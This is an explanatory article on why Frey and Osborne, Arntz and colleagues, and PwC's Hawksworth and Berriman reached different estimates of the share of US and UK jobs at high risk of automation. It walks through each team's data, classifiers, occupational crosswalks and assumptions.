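# How John Hawksworth's PwC estimate of automation risk differed from Frey and Osborne's

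## How Frey and Osborne reached 47% for the US and 35% for the UK

Between 2013 and 2017, three teams of researchers estimated the share of US jobs at high risk of automation by about the early 2030s. Their estimates were 47%, 38% and 9%, although all three built on the same expert judgements about 70 occupations.

John Hawksworth, then chief economist at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and his colleague Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist, produced the 38% estimate. They published it, with a figure of 30% for the UK, in PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017). The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn had reached the 9% estimate a year earlier. Both teams were responding to the 47% estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford.

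In all three studies, "high risk" means an estimated probability of automation of 70% or more. Frey and Osborne set this threshold when they sorted occupations into low, medium and high risk, with cutoffs at 30% and 70%. PwC kept it so that readers could compare the figures.

The probability describes what machines could do, not whether employers will use them. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. As an example of resistance, they cited a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records that the UK government scrapped in 2011 after doctors opposed it. They also left out any jobs new technology might create, and used the 2010 mix of US jobs. Their time frame was loose, "perhaps a decade or two". PwC gave the same warning about its own figures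 and those of the other two teams.

### Seventy judgements

No existing data recorded how automatable each occupation was. This could not be inferred from employment history either, because the technologies that interested Frey and Osborne, machine learning and mobile robots, had hardly reached most workplaces. They took their strategy from research on offshoring, where economists had used two methods to rank occupations by how easily they could be moved abroad. One was to read each job description and assign a score by judgement, which is hard to replicate and leaves room for the researcher's own beliefs. The other was to compute a ranking from standard survey variables, but past attempts had put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move and data entry clerks among the hardest. Frey and Osborne combined the two methods by judging a small number of occupations by hand and using survey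 variables to extend those judgements to the rest.

Both halves of Frey and Osborne's method used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities typical of each occupation. Labour market analysts supplied the original entries, and surveys of workers and occupational experts keep them up to date. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations, with written descriptions of each one's particular tasks and ratings on scales common to all occupations. Frey and Osborne merged some entries to fit the official occupational classification, for which employment figures exist. They also dropped catch-all titles that had no O*NET data, which held about 3% of employment. This left 702 occupations with 138 million jobs.

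Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of the 702 occupations 1 or 0, using O*NET task descriptions and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought all of its tasks could be specified well enough, assuming large amounts of data were available, for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. The group allowed for employers simplifying a task first, as builders do when they assemble part of a house in a factory to avoid the irregularities of the site.

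These 70 hand labels are the expert judgements that all three studies share. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, which they saw as a protection against bias. The 70 are therefore not a random sample, and the occupations that were harder to judge were among the 632 left to the statistical model.

### From nine ratings to a probability

Frey and Osborne argued that three kinds of work would remain hard to automate for the next decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered or irregular surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding, persuading or caring for other people. They called these engineering bottlenecks and chose nine O*NET variables to measure them.

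Eight of the nine variables measure the level of an ability or skill that the job demands, and O*NET gives examples of the levels. For manual dexterity, a low level is screwing in a light bulb, a medium level is packing oranges into crates as fast as possible, and a high level is open-heart surgery. The ninth, cramped work space, records how often the job puts people in awkward positions. The table gives the average rating on each variable for the occupations in each risk band.

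| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creativity | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
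| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

The creative and social ratings fall from left to right, as the bottleneck argument implies, while the physical ratings mostly rise. High-risk occupations require more dexterity on average than low-risk ones, presumably because the low-risk band contains many managers, teachers and other professionals who do little work with their hands. The average dexterity ratings for the medium and high bands are close, although Frey and Osborne held that perception and dexterity explain why jobs such as installation and repair are in the medium band rather than the high one.

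The next step was to find out from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings go together with the label, and to apply that relation to all 702. The model gives each occupation a hidden number, f, which depends on its nine ratings and which one can think of as its automatability. The logistic function turns f into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when f is 0, 0.88 when f is 2, and 0.12 when f is −2. The 70% cut-off corresponds to an f of about 0.85.

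Frey and Osborne tried models that differ in how f can depend on the ratings. In ordinary logistic regression, f is a weighted sum, so an extra point of originality shifts f by the same amount whatever the other eight ratings are. They settled on a Gaussian process classifier, which treats f as an unknown function, on the assumption that occupations with more similar ratings have more similar values of f. An occupation therefore gets a high probability if its ratings are close to those of several occupations labelled 1, and a low one if they are close to those of occupations labelled 0. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability closer to 0.5. This model can also pick up interactions, such as a rating that matters only when another is high.

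To choose between the models, Frey and Osborne split the 70 occupations at random into two halves, fitted each model to one half and compared its predictions with the hand labels in the other. They did this 100 times and averaged the results. They judged the models mainly by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupation that the experts labelled automatable than to a randomly chosen one that they did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The Gaussian process classifier reached 0.894 and logistic regression reached 0.827.

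Frey and Osborne concluded that their judgements were consistently related to the O*NET variables, and that slight changes to the set of 70 occupations would probably not alter the results much. Both conclusions are fair, but the test only compares the model with the experts. If the experts were wrong in some systematic way, a model that reproduced their labels would score just as well. Later critics examined whether the labels were sound.

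For the final run, Frey and Osborne fitted the classifier to all 70 hand-labelled occupations and computed a probability for all 702 occupations, including those 70. They treated their own labels as noisy measurements of the truth, so the model could contradict an occupation's label if occupations with similar ratings had the opposite one.

### The 47%

To turn the 702 scores into one percentage, Frey and Osborne added up 2010 employment in the occupations that scored above 0.7 and divided it by total employment. The result was 47%. Another 19% of employment was in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

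An occupation with an automation probability of 0.71 adds its whole workforce to the high-risk total, while one at 0.69 adds nobody. Small changes in scores near the threshold can therefore change the headline share a good deal, even if the average score across all workers stays the same.

Most jobs in transport and logistics, office support, and production fell in the high-risk band. Frey and Osborne were more surprised to find many service, sales and construction jobs there too. The sales jobs included cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers, who deal with people but, in Frey and Osborne's view, need little social intelligence. They took such results as a sign that the model could distinguish between occupations within the same broad field. For example, it rated paralegals as high risk and lawyers as low risk.

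The method is occupation-based, however, so it gives every worker in an occupation the same automation score. A paralegal who spends the day searching documents gets the same score as one who spends it with anxious clients. Frey and Osborne did state a narrow limitation. They wrote that because their scores describe the chance of an occupation being fully automated, the scores do not capture variation within an occupation that arises when computers take over some tasks and free workers' time for others. This limitation concerns partial automation and does not address the possibility that two people with the same job title do different work to begin with.

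Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) later used the same kind of classifier in *Creativity vs. Robots* to estimate which occupations are creative. They acknowledged "unavoidable diversity within any individual occupational category" and treated it as a source of error in the labels, but they still gave each occupation a single score.

### Carrying the scores to the UK

The UK figure came from *Agiletown*, a report on London's economy that Frey and Osborne produced with Deloitte in November 2014. *Agiletown* put 35% of UK jobs at high risk of automation over the next two decades and 40% at low risk, leaving 25% at medium risk. For London, the shares were 30% high, 51% low and 19% medium.

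The UK figure is based on the US scores. Bakhshi and colleagues give the fullest account of how those scores were transferred to UK occupations. They used the same procedure for their creativity scores and described it as identical to the one in the Deloitte report. It relies on crosswalks, tables that match the codes of one occupational classification to those of another. No crosswalk linked the US codes directly to the UK ones, so the procedure used the International Labour Organisation's classification as an intermediate step. A crosswalk from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics links the US codes to the international ones, and another from the UK's Office for National Statistics links the international codes to the UK ones.

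The matches between British and American occupations are many to many, and a British occupation often corresponds to several American ones. Its score is then the average of their scores, weighted by US employment. For example, if a British occupation matches one US occupation with a score of 0.9 and 300,000 workers and another with a score of 0.4 and 100,000 workers, its score is 0.775, and all its British workers count as high risk. The last step is to apply the scores to UK employment figures. Bakhshi and colleagues noted the method's core assumption that an occupation demands similar skills in both countries.

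Matching British occupations to American ones produces some odd pairs. Bakhshi and colleagues found that British smiths and forge workers were matched to American forging machine operators, an occupation that O*NET rates at 27 for originality and 0 for fine arts, so the smiths were classed as uncreative. The matching may have distorted the automation scores in a similar way. Deloitte's *From Brawn to Brains*, a follow-up to the 2014 report, gives secondary school teachers a 1% probability of automation and primary and nursery teachers 56%, the same as teaching assistants. The two groups of teachers seem to do work too similar to justify that gap, so the matching is the more likely cause.

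Odd pairs of this kind do not necessarily distort the national total much, and a second calculation gave a similar total. PwC compared its own UK figure with a Bank of England estimate of around 35%, which the Bank had made using its own version of the 2013 analysis.

Like the American figure, the 35% describes potential automation. Deloitte later said that the original predictions had assumed that all barriers to developing and adopting the technology would be overcome. People discussing the results did not always make this clear. In *Computers, robots and tripod martians* (2015), Angus Knowles-Cutler, the Deloitte partner who had written the report with Frey and Osborne a year earlier, said that 30% of London jobs were at high risk of "disappearing".

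### Why the same scores give a lower share in the UK

The UK figure may be lower than the US one because a smaller share of Britons work in high-risk occupations, or because the broader British job categories altered the result. The gap cannot reflect a judgement that machines would do British work less well, since the British scores were derived from the American ones. Bakhshi and colleagues warned that the two figures are "not directly comparable" because the US study covered 702 occupations, while the UK classification has only 369 fairly broad ones.

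The mix of jobs can change the share at risk. London's share was five percentage points below the national figure, even though the scores, categories and crosswalk were the same. According to Motherboard, a technology news site that covered the Deloitte report's release, the report attributed this to the large part of London's workforce already in highly skilled roles. Motherboard also suggested that the UK's larger share of creative jobs might explain some of the gap with the US.

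The creativity figures allow a rough check of that idea. Bakhshi and colleagues put 24% of UK jobs and 21% of US jobs in their most creative band, and 36% and 42% in their least creative one. No job in the most creative band was at high risk of automation in either country, while most jobs in the least creative band were. If the US had the UK's proportions of creative and uncreative work but kept its own rate of high-risk jobs within each band, its 47% would fall to between 41% and 43%, depending on whether the 13% of high-risk employment reported for the middle band is a share of that band or of all US jobs. By this estimate, the difference in creative work is associated with a third to a half of the 12-point gap. The calculation is an inference, not a result from the paper, and it may overstate how much the job mix explains, because the British creativity scores went through the same crosswalk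 and averaging.

Averaging could lower the UK's high-risk share even if the two countries had the same mix of jobs. When a broad British category combines a US occupation well above the 0.7 line with others well below it, the average may fall below 0.7, which takes everyone in the category out of the high-risk group. Averaging can also raise the high-risk share, as in the example of 0.9 and 0.4 above. Overall, though, it draws scores towards the middle, and the medium-risk band is larger in the UK, at 25% against 19% in the US. But the low-risk share is larger too, at 40% against 33%. Averaging would more often shrink the low-risk band than enlarge it, so a real difference in the kinds of jobs people do probably accounts for part of the gap.

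A later study gives some idea of how much the recoding of occupations might matter. In *Measuring disruption, opportunity and resilience*, Kulka and Brown (2018) reapplied the 2013 scores to London for the think tank Centre for London, using their own conversion from US to UK occupations. They found 33% of London jobs at high risk and 48% at low risk, compared with 30% and 51% in the Deloitte report. Some of that three-point difference may come from changes in London's workforce between the two studies.

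The cut-off is less likely to explain the gap between the US and UK figures. In its follow-up, Deloitte described the high-risk band as starting at 66%, not 70%, but if the 2014 report did use the lower cut-off, that would have raised the UK share and narrowed the gap. A direct test would be to regroup the 702 American occupations into the 369 British categories, average their scores in the same way and recompute the US figure. Any drop below 47% would be due to the categories, and any remaining gap with the UK's 35% would come from the jobs themselves.

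## How Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reached 9% from workers' tasks

The 47% and 35% estimates both use one automation score for everyone in an occupation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, published by the OECD in June 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead predicted a separate score for each worker, mainly from the tasks that worker reported doing. Using this approach, which they called task-based, they found 9% of US jobs at high risk.

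### Same job title, different work

Arntz and colleagues started from the point that machines take over tasks, and most occupations include both tasks that machines can do and tasks they cannot. This alone does not count against Frey and Osborne, because their group was supposed to label an occupation automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks. The argument against them also depends on the claim that people with the same job title do different work. Even if machines could do everything in an occupation's standard description, many of the people in it might spend part of their day on something else.

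The paper notes, for example, that bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks have an automation score of 98%, yet only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople score 92%, and only 4% of them work without either.

The 24% and 4% come from a separate US survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, which recorded occupations in more detail than the OECD's data. Blinder and Krueger report in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009) that the survey reached 2,513 people by telephone in the summer of 2008, with a response rate of 17.9%. They were spread over hundreds of occupations, so each of the two shares is probably based on fewer than a hundred answers.

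The retail example is also open to dispute, because Frey and Osborne had already argued that some contact with customers needs little social intelligence. The survey measured how much contact people had, not whether the customer needed a human. When Blinder and Krueger asked people with face-to-face contact whether they could do that work without being physically present, about half said they could do at least a little of it that way. Their answers concern remote work rather than automation, but they suggest that contact is not always essential to the job.

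Autor and Handel (2013) provide better evidence for the general claim in *Putting Tasks to the Test*. They used the same survey to measure how much abstract, routine and manual work people did. Workers' education, other personal characteristics and occupation, divided into 240 detailed categories, together explained only 49% to 65% of the variation in these measures. The rest could be real differences in work or careless answers, and industrial psychologists tend to treat differences within an occupation as measurement error.

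Autor and Handel therefore checked whether the answers predicted pay. Within the same occupation, a one standard deviation increase in abstract work was associated with about 7% higher pay, and the same increase in manual work with about 14% lower pay. Random errors in the answers would not produce this pattern, though unmeasured differences between workers might. Occupation was still their best predictor of a worker's tasks, so a job title carries a good deal of information.

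Similarly, Freund and Mann (2025) project that in office jobs highly exposed to language models, workers who specialise in processing information will lose pay, while those who specialise in dealing with customers and coordinating will gain.

### What PIAAC asks

Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers using data from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in many countries on literacy, numeracy and problem solving and interviews them about their lives and jobs. According to the OECD's *The background questionnaire of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the questions about tasks at work go to people who have a job or had one in the previous 12 months. Arntz and colleagues kept only those in work.

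The questions cover reading, writing, calculation, computer use, problem solving, cooperation, influencing other people, planning and physical work. A typical question, listed in the OECD's *Annex A. Indicators of skills use at work in PIAAC*, is how often the respondent reads directions or instructions. The answers range from "never" to "every day".

Unlike O*NET, PIAAC can show that two bookkeepers do different tasks. The OECD also considers asking people what they do more objective than asking how skilled they are. But the questionnaire doesn't cover how important each task is to the job.

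Arntz and colleagues converted the frequencies into shares of working time. For example, they counted "less than once a week" as 1/7 and "less than once a month" as 1/30, then divided each task's value by the worker's total. If a worker did only two tasks, one every day and the other less than once a week, the shares would be 87.5% and 12.5%. This method treats frequency as duration, so a two-minute phone call every day gets a larger share than a report that takes one full day a week.

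### Several possible scores for each worker

PIAAC does not contain automation scores, so Arntz and colleagues added Frey and Osborne's by matching occupation codes. The PIAAC data included only the first two digits of the international codes, which divide all civilian work into about 40 groups, compared with the 702 American occupations that Frey and Osborne scored.

Each group therefore contains many scores, some of them far apart. For example, paralegals are in the same two-digit group as photographers and chefs, but Frey and Osborne rated paralegals as high risk and the other two as low risk. The occupation code doesn't show which of these jobs a worker has.

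The procedure behind the UK's 35% had dealt with multiple matches by averaging the scores. Arntz and colleagues instead used the worker's own characteristics to judge which score was the most plausible. They treated the true score as missing data and estimated it with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, following a method that the statistician Joseph Ibrahim had published in 1990. It works as follows:

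1. Make one copy of each worker for every score in that worker's occupational group, and give the copies equal weights that add up to 1. A worker with four possible scores becomes four copies with a weight of 0.25 each.
2. Regress the scores on the workers' characteristics, using these weights multiplied by PIAAC's survey weights. The regression is a fractional logit, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.
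3. Predict a score for each worker. All copies of a worker get the same prediction, because they have the same characteristics.
4. Compare the prediction with each possible score, and shift weight towards the scores closest to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

The new weights come from the normal distribution. If d(j) is the gap between the prediction and possible score j, the formula in the paper amounts to

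w(j) = e^(−d(j)²/2) / Σ e^(−d(k)²/2)

where the sum runs over all of the worker's possible scores. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a worker whose possible scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, and the weights come to about 0.53 and 0.47.

The weights stay very close to equal, although one score is five times as far from the prediction as the other. Even the largest possible contrast, gaps of 0 and 1, would give weights of only 0.62 and 0.38. A worker's copies have the same effect on this regression as a single worker with the copies' weighted average score, which rises only from 0.60 to 0.62 in the example.

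It is unclear from the paper whether Arntz and colleagues applied the formula on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. If they used 0 to 1, they fitted the regression to something close to the average score of each two-digit group, and such averages are rarely extreme. If they used 0 to 100, the formula would give practically all the weight to the score of 0.9.

### What raises and lowers a score

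The approach is called task-based, but the model also includes many characteristics that are not tasks.

| Type | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Worker | Gender, age, education |
| Tested skills | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving |
| Job and employer | Public or private sector, firm size, income, hourly or monthly pay, education and experience required, responsibility for staff, level of computer use, whether the worker feels underused or needs more training |
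| Tasks | Cooperating with others, plus the shares of working time spent on 25 tasks, such as selling, presenting, negotiating, planning, solving problems, working with the hands, filling in forms and programming |

A task has a negative effect in the model if, after allowing for the other predictors, people who do a lot of it tend to work in occupations that Frey and Osborne scored low. No expert judged whether machines could do the tasks, so the scores for individual workers still derive from the scores for occupations, and ultimately from the 70 hand labels.

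Presenting, influencing people, programming, and reading books or professional publications all lower the predicted score considerably. Selling raises it the most, and working with the fingers or hands and exchanging information also raise it. Required education has a large effect too. The published coefficients imply that a worker whose score would otherwise be 0.50 would score 0.38 if the job required a tertiary qualification. If the worker instead spent an extra three percentage points of working time on influencing people, about one standard deviation, the score would fall only to 0.47.

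These estimates don't match the bookkeeper and salesperson examples well. Arntz and colleagues wrote that scores are lower in jobs that require cooperation, but moving from the bottom to the top of the cooperation scale only lowers a score from 0.50 to 0.49. Face-to-face contact is not a predictor in the model, and selling, which often involves it, raises the score. Persuading, presenting and training others do reduce it, but the two examples are about having any contact or group work, which lowers scores little or not at all.

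### The results

When Arntz and colleagues assigned each American worker in PIAAC the score of their occupational group, most jobs had either a very high or a very low score, as in Frey and Osborne's study. When they predicted scores from workers' tasks instead, the two peaks in the distribution moved towards the middle. The median American score was 35%, and only 9% of workers were at high risk.

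Arntz and colleagues explained the drop from 47% to 9% by the variety of tasks within occupations. PwC later questioned the 9% figure. In their own follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage gave 38% instead of 47% as the occupation-based starting point.

The remaining risk was concentrated among people with little education. In the US, 44% of workers who had finished only lower secondary school were at high risk, compared with 1% or fewer of those with a university degree. Some of this contrast comes from the method, which uses education as one of its predictors of risk.

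Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn applied the US coefficients to workers in 20 other countries, assuming that people with the same tasks and other characteristics face the same risk everywhere. The data for some countries lacked certain variables, so the researchers re-estimated the US model without them. Leaving out the type of pay hardly changed the US results, but also leaving out the job's educational requirements changed them noticeably. The researchers had to leave out both variables for Canada and advised caution about the Canadian figure.

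The average across the 21 countries was 9%. Germany, Austria and Spain had the highest share at 12%, and South Korea and Estonia the lowest at 6%. Arntz and colleagues noted a similar figure in a survey of German employees, 13% of whom thought machines were likely to replace their job. The survey is a weak check because it measures what workers expect rather than what machines can do.

To find out why countries differed, Arntz and colleagues reweighted each country's workers to match the American mix of industries, occupations or education levels, and recalculated the share at high risk. Austrians' work was harder to automate than that of Americans with the same education, but Austria still had a higher share at high risk because more of its workers had low or medium qualifications. The high-risk share also tended to be lower in countries that invested more in information technology. Employers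 there may already have automated the easiest tasks, so a high share can partly reflect automation that has yet to happen.

The UK's share was 10%, slightly above the American 9%, whereas the occupation-based estimates had been 35% for the UK and 47% for the US. Before rounding, the new gap was 1.3 points, and in the reweighting the mix of occupations accounted for 1.2 of them. A gap this small could easily be due to sampling error. Still, the British mix of jobs came out slightly more automatable than the American one, although the occupation-based estimates had seemed to imply the opposite.

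## How Hawksworth and Berriman reached 38% and 30% at PwC

In their OECD study, Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's automation scores but found only a fifth as many American jobs at high risk. PwC called a gap of that size "still surprising", even allowing for the move from analysing occupations to analysing tasks. To explain the gap, Hawksworth and Berriman repeated the study on the same PIAAC data and then built their own model. They accepted that looking at individual workers' tasks lowers the high-risk share somewhat, but concluded that the OECD method had greatly exaggerated the effect.

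Hawksworth had already worked with Frey on PwC's *New job creation in the UK* (2015), in which they estimated that about 6% of British workers in 2014 had types of job that did not exist in 1990, most of them in computing. Hawksworth and Frey took the share of new job types in each occupation from American data and assumed it was similar in the UK, much as Frey and Osborne had done with the automation scores.

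### Repeating the OECD study

Hawksworth and Berriman described their method in a two-page technical annex. They first used US Census Bureau crosswalks to rebuild the OECD paper's US dataset, including its weighted copies of each worker.

They then ran the same EM algorithm and regression as Arntz and colleagues, and reported the same shift of scores from the extremes towards the middle. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the 9%.

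Next, Hawksworth and Berriman reran the model with three sets of predictors, each larger than the last. With the first set, the scores clustered near the centre. As they added predictors, the model became more accurate, the scores spread out towards the occupation-based distribution, and the share above 70% rose. They therefore concluded that the low share in the OECD study was "more an artefact of their methodology" than a fact about the data.

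Suppose, for example, that half of all workers have a true score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A model with no useful information would predict the average, 0.5, for everyone, and nobody would count as high risk. As the predictors got better at telling the two groups apart, the predictions would move towards 0.9 and 0.1, and the high-risk share would eventually reach 50%. It is harder to judge how much of the gap between 9% and 38% this explains. The annex plots the three distributions as curves but doesn't give the predictors in each set, the measures of accuracy or the resulting high-risk shares.

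### The replacement model

In the OECD study, a single regression both adjusted the weights and produced the final scores. Hawksworth and Berriman separated the two jobs:

1. They used the EM algorithm only to weight the scores that each worker might have.
2. They trained a separate classifier on the weighted American data.
3. They applied the classifier to the original US dataset, in which each worker appears once, and recalibrated it.
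4. They applied the recalibrated model to the UK, Germany and Japan.

The annex does not name the type of classifier, list its predictors or give its accuracy. The main article says only that the algorithm links automatability to the tasks in a job and to characteristics such as the education and training it requires, which is not enough detail to reproduce the 38%.

Some of the missing detail appeared in PwC's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021), a report for the UK government by a team that included both men. Its wording implies that the 2017 classifier was still a form of logistic regression. It also explains that PwC recalibrated the scores to match the ratio of 1s to 0s among Frey and Osborne's hand labels for the relevant occupations.

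Recalibration could change the high-risk share considerably, because it can move many workers across the 70% line at once. By PwC's count, 38 of the 70 hand labels, or 54%, were 1s. Those occupations were not a random sample, so there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in the workforce. PwC did not publish the high-risk share before recalibration.

According to the 2017 annex, PwC used the EM algorithm to set the weights, but according to the 2021 report, PwC left them equal because it had found in 2017 that adjusting them did not improve the model. The difference may have had little effect on the result, since the algorithm may have left the weights almost equal.

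### Results for four countries

PwC estimated that 38% of US jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, compared with 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan. The UK figure amounts to 10.4 million jobs.

Arntz and colleagues, using the same survey, had put the UK slightly above the US. In PwC's results the US was eight points higher, and almost all of that gap came from differences within industries. The largest difference was in finance and insurance, where 61% of American jobs were at high risk and 32% of British ones. Hawksworth and Berriman attributed this to education. They said that British finance includes many highly qualified people who work in international markets in the City of London, while more American staff serve domestic retail customers. These are partly different occupations, so a gap within an industry does not mean that people in the same occupation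 work differently in the two countries.

Japan's larger manufacturing sector alone would have put its share of jobs at high risk four points above the UK's, but lower estimated risk within industries reduced it by 13 points. In wholesale and retail, for example, 25% of Japanese jobs were at high risk, compared with 44% of British ones. Japanese sales workers spent more time planning and organising relative to manual work. 60% of them said they needed further training, compared with 10% of British sales workers, and 65% said they felt challenged at work, compared with 8%. Gaps that wide may partly reflect how people in the two countries answer survey questions. If PwC's model used these answers as predictors, the gaps could have lowered Japan's share even if the work was the same.

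In PwC's August 2017 podcast *How will automation impact jobs?*, Hawksworth called the Japanese results "a bit surprising" because Japan was the country furthest ahead in robotics.

Among UK workers, the high-risk share varied most by education. It was 46% for those educated to GCSE level (exams taken at 16) or lower, 36% for those with intermediate qualifications and 12% for graduates. The share was 35% for men and 26% for women, partly because men held most of the jobs in transport and manufacturing.

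### Why retail scored higher than health care

IBTimes UK's *Robots could affect up to 30% of existing UK jobs* quoted Hawksworth as saying that a "key driver" of the industry estimates was that manual and routine tasks are more susceptible to automation. That fits the estimates that 56% of UK transport jobs were at high risk, compared with 9% in education. It does not explain the gap between the UK's two largest industries, wholesale and retail (44%) and health and social work (17%). PwC sorted tasks into six broad groups, such as manual, routine and social, and no group's share of working time differed by more than about four percentage points between the two industries.

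The workers and the requirements of their jobs differed more.

| Share of UK workers | Wholesale and retail | Health and social work |
|---|---|---|
| In jobs at high risk | 44% | 17% |
| GCSE-level education or lower | 28% | 11% |
| Graduates | 15% | 33% |
| In jobs with high educational requirements | 14% | 44% |
| In jobs requiring over a year's experience | 32% | 48% |
| Needing more training at work | 14% | 29% |
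| Responsible for other staff | 30% | 41% |

Hawksworth and Berriman concluded that job requirements, above all education, were the main reason for the gap between retail and health. Workers' own education can account for only a small part of it. If workers at each level of education faced the national rates of 46%, 36% and 12% in both industries, the high-risk share would be about 35% in retail and 29% in health, a gap of 6 points instead of 27.

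The education a job requires seems to matter more than the worker's own education. Required education was the most important predictor in the model behind PwC's 2021 report, ahead of time spent reading books, planning other people's activities and giving presentations. Tasks may still explain some of the gap, because PwC's comparison sorts them into six broad groups and does not show selling separately. Arntz and colleagues found that selling raised a worker's predicted score more than any other task, and shop staff do far more of it than nurses.

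A degree requirement does not itself stop a machine from doing the work. The model can only learn that jobs with such requirements resemble the occupations that Frey and Osborne's group judged hard to automate. This is a weak basis for scoring jobs such as those in social care, where the physical and personal nature of the work is more likely to be the obstacle to automation. PwC acknowledged that some of its health estimates could be too low if Japanese healthcare robots developed further and spread to the UK.

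### Twenty-nine countries and three waves

In PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (February 2018), Hawksworth, Berriman and their colleague Saloni Goel extended the analysis to more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia. The larger sample made comparisons between industries and groups of workers more reliable, but it could not be used to check whether the scores were right, because they still came from the same 70 hand labels.

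The shares tended to be lower in countries where more jobs had high educational requirements (a correlation of −0.55) and, less strongly, where more workers were highly educated (−0.35). Neither correlation is independent evidence, because the model used educational requirements as one of its predictors.

The 2018 report also estimated when jobs might become automatable. The team varied the hand labels for how automatable particular tasks and occupations were across a range of scenarios. They then used results from a computable general equilibrium model to let the high-risk share vary from year to year between 2018 and 2037. This type of model simulates how prices, wages and output across an economy adjust to a change. The report does not describe the scenarios or explain how the team turned the model's results into dates.

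PwC grouped the results into three overlapping waves:

- **Algorithm wave, to the early 2020s:** simple calculations and the analysis of structured data, with finance among the first industries affected.
- **Augmentation wave, to the late 2020s:** repeatable tasks such as filling in forms, and robots in controlled settings such as warehouses.
- **Autonomy wave, to the mid-2030s:** physical work and problem solving in changing surroundings, including driverless vehicles.

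The shares in the table are cumulative.

| | March 2017 estimate | Early 2020s | Late 2020s | Mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 38% | 5% | 26% | 38% |
| Germany | 35% | 3% | 23% | 37% |
| UK | 30% | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Japan | 21% | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| Average of 29 countries | – | 3% | 20% | 30% |

The order of the waves affects who is exposed first. PwC's press release *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust* (2018) put 23% of women's jobs and 16% of men's at high risk by the late 2020s, because women hold more of the clerical jobs. The estimates for the mid-2030s were 26% for women and 34% for men, as driving and other manual work became automatable.

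The US and UK shares were the same as in 2017, but PwC now expected automation to reach them by the mid-2030s instead of the early 2030s. The team said the timings were only a broad indication.

### From jobs at risk to jobs lost

Hawksworth said repeatedly that the 30% was not a forecast of job losses. Think Digital Partners (2017) quoted him saying that replacing a worker with a robot might be technically feasible without being "economically attractive". He also expected regulation, old computer systems and organisational inertia to slow automation, and thought the delay might help by giving people time to adapt. Asked on PwC's podcast whether the method allowed for legal barriers and costs, he replied that the model did not capture them directly.

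Some of these barriers were particular to the UK at the time. Weak wage growth and migration from the EU had made it cheap to hire people, so PwC saw little reason for many firms to risk money on untested machines. It was also unclear who would be liable for an accident involving a driverless vehicle, since it could be the carmaker, the supplier of the sensors or software, or a passenger who failed to take over.

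Hawksworth also cautioned that the estimate left out new jobs. He and Berriman thought that 5% or more of UK jobs in the 2030s might be new kinds of work related to AI and robotics. They expected higher productivity to create more jobs than this, as people spent the extra income on services that are hard to automate, such as health care.

In PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (July 2018), Hawksworth and his colleague Yuval Fertig tried to quantify both caveats. To allow for the barriers, they multiplied the 30% at high risk by two thirds and estimated that 20% of existing UK jobs would be displaced by 2037. They called the fraction reasonable in light of their earlier risk analysis, but did not show how they arrived at it.

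To estimate how many jobs AI would create, they used an earlier PwC estimate that AI could make UK output about 10% higher by 2030. They calculated from this that AI would add about 0.9% a year to output, and assumed it would add the same percentage to employment. Over 20 years, this comes to about 20% more jobs. Their central estimate was that 7.0 million jobs would be lost and 7.2 million created, so the net effect would be almost neutral.

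This balance depends heavily on the two-thirds fraction. Without it, about 10.5 million jobs would disappear, leaving a net loss of about 3.3 million. PwC acknowledged the uncertainty and included more optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

### What PwC changed by 2021

The 2021 report kept the 2017 article's PIAAC data, 70 occupations and 70% cut-off, but used new labels and a different model. In July 2019 PwC asked 13 experts to judge the 70 occupations again. The participants, who included Hawksworth, came more from economics, policy and business than from machine learning. The majority agreed with Frey and Osborne's labels for 62 occupations. Six occupations changed to automatable, including waiters, flight attendants and event planners, and two, surveyors and farm labour contractors, changed to not automatable.

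PwC trained a random forest directly on these labels. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies a worker's job as automatable or not. The worker's score is the share of trees that classify the job as automatable. PwC gave equal weight to each label that might apply to a worker and did not use the EM algorithm.

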